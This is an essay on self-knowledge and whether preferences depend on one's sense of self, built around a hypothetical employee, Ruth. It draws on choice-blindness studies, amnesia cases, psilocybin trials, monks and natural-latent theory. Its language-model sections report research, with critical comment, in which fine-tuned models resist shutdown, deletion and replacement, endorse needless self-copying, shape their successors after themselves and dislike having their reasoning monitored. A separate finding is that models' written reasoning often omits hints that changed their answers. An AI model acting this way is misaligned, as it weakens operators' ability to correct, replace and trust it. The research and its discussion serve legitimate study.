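A participant can reasonably accept the wrong photograph. Suppose she expects one experimenter in a thousand to switch the cards. She has a faint memory of choosing the other face, and such a memory is 20 times as likely if there was a switch as if there wasn't. The odds of a switch are then 20 to 999, or a probability of about 2%, so she should believe she chose the card in her hand. Hohwy and Michael could say that she is inferring what she did from the best evidence available, which the experimenter has falsified. This reasoning doesn't justify the participant who cited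 the earrings. He didn't have to claim a specific reason, but he gave one as readily as people who were describing real choices.

### When the false account changes the preference

Johansson, Hall and colleagues later had people choose again from the same pairs of faces. People who had been given a face they had rejected, and believed they had picked it, were more likely to pick it the second time. This is better evidence than ordinary repeated choices that believing one chose a face can make one prefer it. Someone who ordinarily picks a face twice may have liked it all along, but these participants' first choices suggested that they preferred the other face.

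The same researchers also used the method during the 2010 Swedish election campaign. They asked 162 voters about issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, and secretly altered some answers so that the total favoured the side the voter opposed. The voters then explained their altered answers. They noticed 22% of the alterations, and 92% of the voters accepted the resulting summary of their position. By the end, 48% were open to voting for either coalition, though this figure includes people who were undecided at the start, and people who told a researcher they were open to switching might not have switched when they voted.

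The best evidence on how long such changes last comes from two experiments that Thomas Strandberg published with Hall, Johansson and others in 2018. In the first, 140 people gave their opinions on political issues, and the researchers reversed some of the answers. Some participants only confirmed the answers, while others also had to argue for them. Participants corrected about half of the reversals. When they rated the issues again later in the session and a week after it, their opinions had moved towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those who had argued for the answers. The second experiment, with 232 people, gave the same results. People with better analytical skills corrected more reversals, but those more involved in politics did not.

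Politeness might explain why someone goes along with a researcher for a few minutes, but it explains a week-long shift less well. Participants might still have remembered the false answers and tried to be consistent with them. In either case, the self-account came first and the stated opinion followed, as Velleman's theory predicts. But a week is not long for a political opinion, and these experiments don't show whether the shift lasts a month or a year.

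An older experiment suggests that a preference can return. In 1993 Timothy Wilson and colleagues let women choose a poster to take home, and asked some of them to think first about why they liked or disliked each one. About a third of those women took a humorous poster, while nearly all the others took a reproduction of a painting. Three weeks later, the women who had analysed their reasons were less happy with their posters. Funny posters are easy to praise in words, and these women seem to have chosen what they could justify over what they would enjoy living with. This suggests that giving reasons changed their choice more than their taste. Ruth may likewise talk herself into leaving her job and regret it, or talk herself into staying and still want to go.

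### Oneself and one's friends as witnesses

Personality psychologists have instead asked whether people can say what they are generally like. Simine Vazire and Matthias Mehl (2008) had 80 students predict how often they did 25 everyday things, such as talking on the phone or laughing, compared with other people. Friends and relatives made the same predictions about them. The students then wore a device that recorded short snippets of sound over four days. The two sets of predictions were about equally accurate, with correlations with the recordings averaging around 0.25. Each set sometimes added information that the other lacked.

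In 2010 Vazire compared 165 people's ratings of themselves with ratings by four friends and up to four strangers, and tested the participants' behaviour in the laboratory. People were the best judges of their own anxiety and related traits. Their friends were the best judges of their intelligence and creativity, traits on which vanity or modesty may distort people's opinions of themselves. Friends, strangers and the participants themselves judged how talkative and outgoing the participants were about equally well. In a large meta-analysis, also from 2010, Brian Connelly and Deniz Ones found that ratings by others predicted academic and job performance better than self-ratings.

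We would expect this pattern if people infer their traits from evidence. They have more evidence than their friends about what they feel but no more about what they visibly do, and they are less impartial about what flatters them. Their self-ratings also predict recordings of their behaviour, which should not happen if people simply made up their characters, though a correlation of 0.25 leaves most of the variation unexplained. This self-knowledge does not seem to require an intact life story, since some patients with severe amnesia can still describe their own traits accurately.

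Ruth's friends can also help explain a single decision she made. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, they may be about as good as she is at guessing what moved her, and they may have noticed that her complaints began with the promotion. But Ruth knows that she lay awake on Sunday nights, and a friend who hadn't heard about this would have less evidence.

### Models that explain their answers

Language models offer a comparison with people because researchers can directly examine the process behind a model's explanation. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic slipped hints into questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced how a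 smaller model added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, compares such explanations with those of Gazzaniga's patients. They resemble those of Nisbett and Wilson's students at least as closely, because the model gave the usual account of how people add. Šekrst also describes more mixed results. In a 2026 study by Anish Sathyanarayanan and colleagues, models' answers often did not depend on the reasoning they had written, but the dependence was stronger on harder problems and in models trained to reason. Felix Binder and colleagues found that models predicted their own hypothetical behaviour better than stronger models trained on the same behavioural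 data did. A model can apparently have some privileged information about its own dispositions and still give a false account of how it reached a particular answer. Finding the same combination in a human being is therefore not evidence that she has a self or that she lacks one.

### Which kinds of self-knowledge hold up

People's self-knowledge is most accurate about their traits, though friends often judge those traits as accurately and sometimes more so. This accuracy favours Hohwy and Michael's view over the view that people invent their characters, because we would not expect an invented character to match the recordings.

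The individual reasons people give are much less reliable. People can often report what they consciously considered, but they are poor at detecting influences they would not have counted as reasons, and they can produce a convincing reason for something they never did. Dennett's comparison with a novelist fits best here. Even so, whether Ruth left because of the promotion may have a definite answer, unlike the question of Holmes's mole. She might or might not still have wanted to leave if her colleague had not been promoted, and her saying it was the managers doesn't change which is true.

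People's knowledge of which choices they made falls somewhere in between. They will accept a face they didn't pick or a reversed opinion as their own choice when somebody they trust gives them false evidence, but Strandberg's participants rejected about half of the reversals. Most of the experiments used choices that took seconds and left participants with no record to keep. Ruth wrote her letter herself and has seen it in the drawer many times since, so she is unlikely to be wrong that she wrote it, even if she is wrong about why.

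## Do preferences change when the sense of self is altered or lost?

Strandberg's participants argued for political opinions they had never expressed, and a week later their own opinions had moved towards the ones they had argued for. A stricter test would be to alter a person's whole sense of who she is and check what she still wants. If Ruth's wish to leave is part of her account of herself, it should change or disappear when that account does, and otherwise it should survive.

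A preference that survives the loss of a self-account can't have belonged to it, but one that changes may have belonged to the account or, as Velleman and Byrnes would expect, only been influenced by it. Coffee might make Ruth keener to post her letter without her preference belonging to the coffee. Whatever alters someone's sense of self also tends to alter other things. A head injury can impair reasoning, a drug can lift a mood, and years in a monastery can change much else about a person.

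### Forgetting one's own life

In 1995 a student known as W.J. fell and hit her head during her second term at college. Five days later she couldn't recall any events from the previous six or seven months, though she still knew which classes she had taken and who her friends were. In *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient*, Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom (1996) read her 24 everyday words and asked for a memory from the past six months related to each. She recalled none, whereas three other students produced a memory for 96% of the words.

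During W.J.'s amnesia, the researchers also asked her how well each of 80 adjectives had described her since she arrived at college. She rated herself again four weeks later, with her memories back, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.74, close to the 0.78 for two women whose memories had been normal throughout. Her ratings during the amnesia also matched her boyfriend's ratings of her as well as the other women's matched their partners'. She accepted 19 unflattering descriptions, such as "boring" and "undependable", so she wasn't just flattering herself. Her ratings of her school self had a correlation of only 0.53 with her later ratings of herself at college, so she wasn't simply describing the girl she had been at school either. She apparently knew something about what she was like at college without remembering any of it.

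After a motorcycle accident in 1981, Kent Cochrane, whom researchers called K.C., permanently lost the ability to recall any event from his life. The psychologist Endel Tulving asked him to rate his own traits on two occasions. His two sets of ratings agreed 78% of the time, and his ratings agreed with his mother's ratings of him 73% of the time.

If people worked out what they are like by recalling past events, W.J. and K.C. could not have known their own traits. But this self-knowledge has limits. *Who Are You?*, a study of seven people with severe amnesia for everything since their brain damage, found that their ratings of their own personalities stayed stable for a year but differed from their caregivers' ratings. The gap narrowed when the caregivers rated the patients as they had been before the damage, which suggests that the patients' self-descriptions had stopped updating. This is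 a problem for the view that people keep inferring their traits from new evidence, unless that inference depends on forming new memories.

Neither W.J. nor K.C. had lost the whole story of their lives. W.J. was missing only months of memories, and K.C. could put the significant events of his life in order on a timeline, according to *Those with episodic amnesia are not 'stuck in time'*, from Washington University in St. Louis. K.C. knew his life roughly as a reader knows a person from a biography, and a narrative theorist could reply that this is enough of a story. But he had no sense of having been there, which is close to what Strawson says about himself and the boat.

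### Sooner or later

Such people's choices matter more here than their traits, because traits are not preferences. Economists measure how much weight someone gives the future by offering a choice between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later. A common formula puts the present value of an amount *A*, due in *D* days, at *A*/(1 + *kD*), where *k* is higher for people who favour the present more. If *k* is 0.01, $100 due in 100 days is worth $50 now, and if *k* is 0.05, it is worth about $17.

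When Tulving asked K.C., who had amnesia, what he would be doing the next day, K.C. paused for a long time and said that he didn't know. He described his state of mind as "blank". Yet *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel* (Kwan, Craver and colleagues, 2011) found that he systematically valued later rewards less than immediate ones, and that his discount rate, *k*, was within the range of people without amnesia. If caring about the future required imagining oneself in it, his *k* should have been very high, and he should have taken whatever money he could get at once. He also scored as low as possible for hedonism on a personality test. His choices between gambles showed common biases, such as overvaluing a certain win, which some theorists had explained by people imagining how much they would regret losing.

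K.C. was not unusual among people with amnesia. Kwan (2015), in *Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time*, tested several others who had difficulty imagining their futures in detail. They gave normal weight to later rewards and were normally sensitive to risk. Healthy people become more willing to wait for money when reminded of an event they expect around the time it is due, such as a holiday. *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice*, by Kwan, Craver and colleagues, compared six people with amnesia to 20 without and found that such reminders could still change the patients' choices. Other researchers, working with different patients, concluded that this effect does depend on the damaged part of the brain. So the ability to imagine one's future may add to patience, but ordinary patience doesn't seem to depend on it.

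This is the best evidence that some preferences don't depend on a remembered life or an imagined future, but nobody measured K.C.'s patience before his accident, so it may have changed and still fallen within the normal range. People could also do the tasks using general knowledge of what money is worth to them, which amnesia tends to spare.

If Ruth forgot everything that had happened at the firm, including the managers, the promotion and the dull years, she would probably still prefer interesting work to dull work, but she might no longer want to resign. She would have lost the information she had based that wish on, just as she would stop wanting to avoid a restaurant if she forgot that it had once made her ill. The change would therefore not show that the wish had belonged to her life story.

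### Losing the feeling of being someone

Amnesia probably left K.C.'s minimal self intact, since he presumably still felt that his thoughts were his own. People who report ego dissolution on psychedelic drugs say that even this feeling disappeared for a while. Even if Metzinger's doubts about these reports are justified, the reports indicate a large change in people's sense of who they are, so it makes sense to ask whether they wanted different things afterwards.

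In 2006 Roland Griffiths and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University gave 36 volunteers who had never taken a psychedelic a high dose of psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, in one session and the stimulant methylphenidate in another. By the researchers' criteria, which include feeling free of the limits of one's personal self, 22 of them had a complete mystical experience on psilocybin and 4 had one on the stimulant. Two months after taking psilocybin, volunteers reported more positive changes in their attitudes and in how they treated others than they did after the stimulant. Friends, relatives and colleagues who rated them noticed small changes in the same direction.

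Later work at Johns Hopkins linked such changes more closely to the experience itself. In 2011 Katherine MacLean and colleagues reported that openness, the personality trait that covers curiosity and an interest in art and new ideas, had risen in the 30 of 52 volunteers who had a complete mystical experience, but not in the others. The increase was still present more than a year later. In 2016 Griffiths and colleagues reported that 51 patients with life-threatening cancer became less depressed, less anxious and less afraid of death after a high dose of psilocybin. The patients who had the strongest mystical experiences tended to benefit most. This fits the idea that people who have felt their sense of self disappear will fear death less.

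It also fits other explanations. Patients who respond more strongly to the drug might have both a more intense experience and a bigger improvement in mood, without either causing the other. Volunteers can also usually tell what they have taken. In a 2022 trial that compared psilocybin with an antihistamine for alcohol dependence, participants guessed correctly more than 90% of the time. A volunteer who expects the drug to transform her, and knows that she got it, has reason to look for a transformation and report one. Expectation can produce reported effects even without a drug. In 2020 Jay Olson and colleagues gave 33 students a placebo at a staged party and told them it resembled psilocybin, and 61% reported some effect.

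Even a sincere volunteer may be wrong about what has changed. In *Consciousness Catching Its Own Tail*, an interview, the cognitive scientist Ruben Laukkonen says that psychedelics seem to loosen the brain's higher-level expectations, so that new ways of seeing one's life come easily and are convincing whether or not they are true. He says that he has repeatedly produced false insights in experiments, and that a claim can seem true just because it arrives with an unrelated feeling of discovery. So a volunteer who concludes under psilocybin that she has never cared about money may have discovered a preference, acquired one or merely had a strong feeling while thinking about money. Even a mistaken insight would become true if she then gave up a well-paid job, as Velleman would predict.

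Having people make choices avoids part of this problem. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. Anthony Gabay and colleagues found in 2018 that people rejected fewer unfair offers under psilocybin than under a placebo. The drug changed their choices, at least for a few hours, but it also changes mood and attention, so this does not show that a weaker sense of self was responsible.

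Advanced meditators are harder to study, because researchers can't randomly assign volunteers to twenty years of practice. Laukkonen expects a lasting change in a meditator's sense of self to be hard to detect in the brain, since she still needs a working model of the world. He thinks it would show instead in how readily she changes her mind and how little she defends her beliefs. Even if his prediction is right, people who stay with meditation for decades may have been like that when they started.

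In a 2021 experiment, Michael Poulin and colleagues led participants to think of themselves either as independent individuals or in terms of their relationships. The participants then did a brief mindfulness exercise or a comparison exercise, and the researchers asked them to volunteer for a charity. Mindfulness made volunteering 33% less likely among those thinking of themselves as independent and 40% more likely among those thinking of their relationships. The exercise apparently strengthened whichever motives went with a person's current idea of herself. No participant lost a sense of self, and the effect may have lasted only as long as the session, but the preference did change with how participants thought of themselves.

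### Monks who deny the self

A volunteer on psilocybin may lose the feeling of being a self without holding any theory about the self. Tibetan monks learn the doctrine that there is no self, and if Śāntideva was right, it should make them fear their own deaths less and give more weight to strangers' lives. Parfit drew a similar conclusion in the twentieth century and said he found it consoling.

In 2018 Shaun Nichols, Nina Strohminger, Arun Rai and Jay Garfield compared Tibetan Buddhist monastics with lay Tibetans, lay Buddhists in Bhutan, Hindus and Westerners. They asked participants about the continuity of the self, their fear of death, and their willingness to give up a slightly longer life so that somebody else could live longer. The monastics denied the continuity of the self most strongly, but they were also significantly more afraid of death than any other group and the least willing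 to give up the extra time. The researchers had expected them to be less afraid and more generous.

One explanation Nichols and colleagues considered is that these monastics had studied the doctrine but were not long-term meditators. That fits Garfield's comparison of the self with the Müller-Lyer illusion, since a monk could be convinced that he has no self and still react to the thought of death as though he had one. On this reading, what the monks say about themselves changed but whatever drives their fear of death did not, although the word "self-account" covers both.

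The comparison can't rule out other explanations, because people weren't randomly assigned to become monks. People who think a lot about death may be more likely to enter a monastery, and monastic training includes deliberate reflection on death. A monk who believes that a human life is a rare chance to escape rebirth might also want a few extra months to work toward that goal. His belief would then be affecting his preferences, but not in the way Śāntideva hoped.

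The result still counts against the claim that preferences simply follow from beliefs about the self. Ruth could read Hume, agree with him completely, and worry about her career as much as before.

### Teaching a model what "I" means

Researchers cannot give a person a new belief about the self without changing anything else, but they can come closer to this with language models. They can fine-tune a model by training it further on a small set of examples, then compare its answers with those of the original. In 2026, James Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models to claim that they were conscious. The models also began to express preferences absent from the training examples, including sadness about being shut down and a dislike of having their reasoning monitored. The effect was largest in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and smaller in two models with publicly available weights.

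In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (October 2026) changed what the word "I" refers to, using five definitions. The first identifies the model with its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The others identify it with one running process and the conversation in progress, with the whole family of related models, with the goal it is pursuing, or with its stable preferences. Each definition also specifies what would count as the same individual and what would end it. For example, a model that is its weights survives on any computer that holds a copy of them and ends when no copy remains.

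Hao and Ho prepared 1,200 short exchanges for each definition, in which a user asks about the model's identity and the model answers according to that definition. A second model checked that none of the answers contained preferences, intentions, value judgements or claims to consciousness. Hao and Ho then trained five open-weight models, from OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Google, on each definition separately, producing 25 variants.

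In the main test, each variant played a system that checks records. An operator proposed to end one thing about the system and let it decide. For example, the operator might propose replacing its parameters and deleting every copy of the old ones, adding that either set would do the job. Each variant answered each question 64 times, with the options in a different order half the time, and another model sorted the answers into approvals and rejections.

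Hao and Ho report that training made models more likely to reject whichever change would end what the models now called "I". The increase was 45 percentage points when "I" meant the weights, 52 for the running process, 27 for the family, 8 for the goal and 24 for preferences. Hao and Ho describe these as increases over the untrained models, but the rates for individual models in their appendix do not support this. The table gives the averages of those rates.

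| What "I" meant in training | Rejected by untrained models | Rejected by models with this definition | Rejected by models with the other four definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 53% | 71% | 24% |
| Running process | 29% | 62% | 7% |
| Model family | 39% | 82% | 58% |
| Goal | 69% | 69% | 62% |
| Preferences | 97% | 91% | 67% |

Each row concerns the change that would end the thing named in the first column. The published increases are within four points of the gap between the last two columns, so they appear to compare each definition with the other four. Compared with the untrained models, the rise is 18 points for weights, 32 for the running process and 43 for the family, with no rise for goals and a slight fall for preferences. A 24-point rise for preferences was impossible because the untrained models already rejected 97% of proposals to replace them. The untrained figures are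 also uncertain, since OpenAI's model refused to answer most of these questions and reached a decision about its parameters only 9 times in 64.

In the corrected comparison, telling a model that it is its weights, its process or its family made it more protective of that thing. Telling it that it is its preferences did not make it more protective of them, but telling it that it is something else made it more willing to give them up, even though they were never mentioned in that training. Models that identified with their family rejected a change of preferences only 41% of the time.

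In another scenario, models chose which three features of the current system should carry over to a second one. Models trained to identify with their weights put the weights first in 90% of answers, compared with 5% for models without this training. Models trained to identify with their preferences put preferences first in only 5%. This may be partly because the option used the phrase "presentation preferences", which sounds like a taste in formatting.

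### Copies and successors

Parfit argued that if a perfect duplicate of you survives, you may have what matters in survival even if the duplicate is not you. He could only illustrate this with imaginary cases, but a language model can exist in many places at once, which lets Hao and Ho test the idea. Models trained to identify with their weights, goals or preferences said that an identical system running elsewhere was themselves in 70% to 83% of answers, while untrained models almost never did. Models that identified with one running process never did. The high rates are not very surprising, since those models were trained to treat anything with the same weights, for instance, as themselves.

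Their answers about being replaced are more informative. An operator proposed to shut the model down, delete its parameters and give its work to another system. Models that identified with their weights approved 74% of the time when the other system was an exact copy, but only 18% of the time when it came from an unrelated series. Models that identified with a single process approved 11% of the time for a copy and 5% for an unrelated system. Untrained models approved 47% of the time for a copy and 58% for an unrelated system. The trained models applied a definition of survival to a decision that their training had never raised, much as Parfit hoped his readers would.

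Hao and Ho are most concerned about replication. They asked whether to make a complete copy of the model when the place it would go already had a working system, so the copy would serve no purpose. Untrained models approved in 15% of answers, and models trained with one of the four definitions that allow for copies approved in 42% to 53%. Approval rose in four of the five models but fell in Google's, from 69% before training to between 3% and 12% after. Training also raised approval of copying an unrelated system, from zero to between 13% and 29%, so part of the effect is a general tolerance for copying.

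In the last set of questions, the model was in charge of building its own replacement. Untrained models set the replacement up to follow the operator in 96% of answers. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences made it a continuation of themselves in 43% to 48%. When the trained models could change the mix of lessons about identity in the replacement's training, they mostly gave more weight to their own definition of "I".

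Hao and Ho conclude that the models reproduced themselves against the operator's instruction, and that training a model on a self-description could therefore make it unsafe to let models build their successors. The scenario doesn't quite support the first conclusion, because it leaves the decision to the model and no instruction rules out making the successor a continuation. The models also may not have been trying to continue themselves. In another scenario, trained models nearly always passed on their own goal, preferences or lineage, but untrained models did the same for preferences. When Hao and Ho asked three of the models to configure the replacement for an unrelated system, the trained versions made almost the same choices as they had for their own, so they may simply favour keeping things as they are.

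The paper lists other limits. Each variant was trained once, on a small set of examples built from templates, and the study did not check whether the effects survive further training. Every test was a hypothetical question with fixed options. No model had access to tools or to its own weights, so the results concern what models say they would choose. A model that could copy itself might not act as it had answered, whether it had approved of copying or not.

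### What the training left alone

The training examples never included the idea that ending is bad. The models had probably learned that from human writing, in which people rarely welcome their own destruction. If so, the training redirected an existing wish to survive, as though it had changed what "me" referred to and the models' existing attitudes had carried over. This is similar to Byrnes's account of the woman who can't get out of bed, in which an idea attracts or repels her partly because of what it implies about her.

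Changing a model's description of itself can also have uneven effects. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) trained models on text about autonomy, inner perception and self-preservation, then measured their behavior in conversation rather than their stated preferences. It tested whether they committed to answers, stayed accurate when a user disagreed, tended to side with the user, and changed their minds when pressed. These behaviors did not change together, and the pattern depended on the starting model. The effects of a trained self-description apparently can't be predicted from its wording alone.

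Models may also have something more like a minimal self, which such training does not necessarily change. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, presented the same text to 25 open-weight models as the model's own message, as the user's, and as an instruction from the system. In 13 of the models, internal activity distinctly marked the message labelled as the model's own. Seven of those 13 could correctly say which messages were theirs, and no model without the mark could. The mark also affected behaviour in a game where the writer of a particular message knows a secret number and the other player has to guess it. In the models that could play the game properly, altering the mark changed how often they acted as the player who knew the number, even though they were not asked who had written what. Their accuracy at arithmetic did not change.

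A model can have both a way of distinguishing its own words from other people's and a learned account of what it is, and researchers can alter either one. Altering the distinction changed which role the model took in the game, and altering the account changed what it tried to protect.

### Which preferences moved

Preferences about oneself changed most clearly. People's and models' views of what they were had some influence on whether they would accept deletion, whether they thought a copy was good enough, and perhaps how frightening they found death. K.C.'s preferences about money and risk seem to have needed neither a remembered past nor an imagined future. That makes sense if a preference can depend on an account of the self only when the account bears on what the preference is about, so that someone can want $100 next month without a theory of who will receive it.

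Two results don't fit this pattern. The monastics' preference about their own deaths should have been the easiest to change, but in their case less belief in a self went with more fear of death. In the mindfulness experiment, thinking of themselves differently changed how willing people were to help a charity. The pattern may also reflect what researchers happened to measure. They asked K.C. about money and gambles but not whether he would accept replacement by a duplicate, and they asked the language models about deletion but not about $50 now or $100 later. A much better test would ask the same people both kinds of question before and after a change in their sense of self.

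Ruth's wish is about herself, since she wants to be the one who leaves. If her father had founded the firm and she had grown up thinking of it as part of herself, leaving might seem like abandoning herself. If she stopped thinking of it that way, she might feel able to leave. Her taste for interesting work could stay the same throughout.

If the language models have no inner owner, they show that a new self-description can redirect a system's choices without an owner's approval. But a model learns both its attitudes and its self-description from text, and the examples that teach it the description adjust the same network that makes its choices, so it may be unsurprising that the description affects the choices. Humans feel hunger, fear of falling and attachment to their parents before they can describe themselves. The monastics' fear of death may likewise be older than their philosophy, and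 a model that learned about death only by reading is a poor guide to how firmly that fear would resist persuasion.

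## When would two predictive models find the same person?

Ruth's brother, her employer and a computer model might all forecast her behaviour well, yet each might use a variable that has no meaning in the others' forecasts. This raises the questions of what makes a variable more than just useful to one forecaster, and when two forecasters who use different variables are tracking the same thing.

### Descriptions that save space

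Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, took up the first problem because philosophers had attacked his comparison of beliefs to centres of gravity for opposite reasons. One thought centres of gravity were obviously useful fictions, and another thought they were obviously real. Dennett replied that abstract objects are easy to define. His own "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, has the same standing as a centre of gravity but is useless. He wanted to know which abstract objects deserve to be taken seriously, and he began with some pictures.

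Each picture consists of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. A program printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which makes five black bars, and then added a different amount of random noise to each picture. Transmitting a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the bars are still visible, sending "bars, with these exceptions" takes fewer. By Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anybody has thought of it. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, an efficient code still needs only about 730 bits. In the noisiest picture, listing the exceptions takes as many bits as describing the bars saves, so there is no pattern by this criterion, although the same program made the picture.

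A description that saves space also helps people bet on what comes next. Dennett imagines Jones, who bets that the bars will continue and allows for many errors. Brown, who has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, makes fewer errors but has to work much harder for each prediction. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no ground for calling only one of their patterns real.

Dennett thinks beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, somebody could arrange trillions of these cells into a computer that plays chess. Calculating its next move cell by cell would be hopeless, but anyone who took the intentional stance towards it could make a good guess in their head. Dennett thinks the stance saves as much work when we predict people. He contrasts its success with astrology,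 because he says people have made money only by selling astrological patterns to others, never by betting on them.

By this standard, "Ruth is careful" describes something real if it shortens the record of what she does and improves bets about what she will do, but it need not be the only description that does so. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella and agree about most, but not all, of her beliefs and desires. Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Each is right in some of the cases where they differ, and neither can use his failures to improve his interpretation. Dennett argues that there may then be no fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. He adapted this argument from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who held that two schemes for translating a language could fit everything its speakers do and still conflict.

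Dennett shows that such a case is conceivable, but not that it is common. He concedes that in many cases one interpretation would eventually prove better. But if Ruth's case were like Ella's, her brother could see her as careful and her employer could see her as restless, and no further predictions would favor either view.

### Computing one model's variable from another's

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) also start from Quine's problem, but look for conditions under which it can't arise. They are partly interested in artificial intelligence, since people who want to direct an AI system need to know whether its concepts correspond to theirs. They consider two forecasters whose models of the same data make exactly the same predictions but contain different latent variables. They ask when the first forecaster can be sure that her variable can be computed from the second's,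 whatever the second's turns out to be.

Let *X*₁ be Ruth's emails, *X*₂ her spending, and Λ a latent variable in her brother's model.

Mediation: P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂), for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂

Mediation means that once you know Λ, the emails don't help you predict the spending any better, because Λ accounts for every connection between them. Redundancy means that you could work out Λ from either the emails or the spending alone. The temperature of a gas in a sealed container approximately meets both conditions. Thermometers in two distant corners give the same reading, and once you know the temperature, the movements of the molecules in one corner don't help you predict those in the other.

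A variable can meet one condition and fail the other. A full copy of Ruth's emails mediates, because anyone who has it can learn nothing more from the emails, but it isn't redundant, because nobody could reconstruct it from her bank statements. The month is redundant if both records are dated, but it may not explain why gloomy emails go with train tickets.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Their central theorem is that if one variable is redundant across the two records and another variable mediates between them, the first is computable from the second. The reason is fairly simple when both conditions hold exactly:

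1. Suppose the employer's variable mediates. Once we fix its value, the emails and the spending are independent of each other.
2. The brother's variable is redundant, so it is computable from the emails and also from the spending.
3. So, with the employer's variable fixed, the brother's variable is computable from each of two independent things, and both computations always give the same answer.
4. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither of them varies.
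5. So fixing the employer's variable also fixes the brother's.

The brother therefore doesn't need to know how his sister's employer thinks. If his variable is a natural latent, and the employer's model fully explains how her emails relate to her spending, his variable can be recovered from the employer's. If both variables are natural latents, each can be recovered from the other, and they differ only in their labels.

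The guarantee also requires redundancy. The employer's model might just store the emails, and stored emails mediate. The brother's variable can be computed from every possible rival only if it can be computed from the emails alone. By the same argument, it must also be computable from the spending alone.

Real records hardly ever determine anything exactly. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, a 2026 post, notes that one percent of noise is enough to destroy an exact natural latent. So the theorem would be useless if it didn't tolerate error. Wentworth and Lorell measure error in bits of uncertainty, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The mediation error, ε_med, is how much the emails still reveal about the spending once the employer's variable is known. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the uncertainty about the brother's variable that remains for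 someone who has only the less informative of the two records. The uncertainty about the brother's variable that remains for someone who knows the employer's is then at most

ε_med + 2ε_red.

### One choice and a hundred and one

An example shows what these conditions require of a person. Suppose Ruth is either careful or restless, with equal probability. Each small choice she makes, such as whether to book a refundable ticket, fits her trait with probability 0.6. Given her trait, her choices are independent of one another.

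The trait mediates exactly, because anyone who knows it learns nothing about one choice from another. It does poorly on redundancy, because a single choice reveals little about the trait. Someone who sees one careful choice should put the probability that Ruth is careful at 60%, which leaves 0.97 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty. Two single choices match only 52% of the time, a connection so weak that a forecaster could describe it without a variable for Ruth.

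The trait becomes easier to recover as the forecaster sees more of her choices. The simplest method is a majority vote, in which the forecaster calls her careful if most of her choices were careful.

| Choices in each record | Majority vote wrong | Uncertainty left about the trait | Most that any other mediating model can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.97 bits | No guarantee |
| 11 | 25% | 0.73 bits | No guarantee |
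| 101 | 2% | 0.08 bits | 0.16 bits |

The last column applies the theorem with a mediation error of zero. For the shorter records, the bound exceeds one bit, the total uncertainty about the trait, so it guarantees nothing. For two records of 101 choices, the bound is 0.16 bits, so anyone who knew the other model's variable could guess Ruth's trait correctly at least 92% of the time. So the trait is a good approximation to a natural latent between two long records, but not between two single choices.

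Dennett's criterion gives a similar answer. Listing Ruth's choices takes one bit each. A code based on her trait averages 0.97 bits per choice but needs one bit at the start to state the trait, so it becomes shorter than the list only at about the thirty-fifth choice. By this criterion, "Ruth is careful" is a real pattern over a year of her life but not over an afternoon.

Most traits are matters of degree. Wentworth and Lorell give a similar example, a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. Somebody flips it a thousand times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this. The second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. Similarly, two forecasters would agree about most people but might disagree about someone close to the middle, for whom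 "careful" and "restless" are both poor descriptions.

Agreement about the trait also doesn't make Ruth very predictable. A forecaster who knows for certain that she is careful still gets her next choice wrong 40% of the time. The 0.6 is an assumption here, and people's actual consistency would have to be measured.

### Ruth at work and Ruth at home

Suppose that Ruth has one trait at work and another at home, and that the two are independent. Her employer has a record of 101 choices at work, and her brother has a record of 101 choices at home. Each can find the trait that governs his own record. But the two records are independent, so a model with no latent variable mediates between them perfectly. By the theorem, any redundant variable must be computable from the model's latent variables, and there are none, so it must be a constant. The employer and the brother therefore can't find any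 informative variable in common.

The result changes if someone divides the same data differently. Suppose one forecaster has everything Ruth did in the spring and the other has everything she did in the autumn, and each record includes 101 choices at work and 101 at home. Both can recover both traits, so the pair of traits is a natural latent between spring and autumn. These forecasters will find one person with two characters, whereas forecasters who compare settings will find two unconnected characters. Wentworth and Lorell assume the two forecasters have already agreed on how to divide the data, but for people the choice of division matters a good deal. Someone who wants to know whether Ruth is a single preference-holder presumably wants a variable that appears in both settings.

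Most people are probably somewhere between these cases. Suppose that Ruth's trait at home matches her trait at work 80% of the time. Her trait at work still mediates, but it is far from redundant, because her choices at home leave at least 0.72 bits of uncertainty about it. A model with no latent variable avoids that problem but leaves a connection of up to 0.28 bits unexplained. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* states that "the thing two variables share" does not, in general, exist. In Ruth's case, each forecaster can learn something about her from the other, but there may be no single variable that both must find.

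### A story that starts to predict

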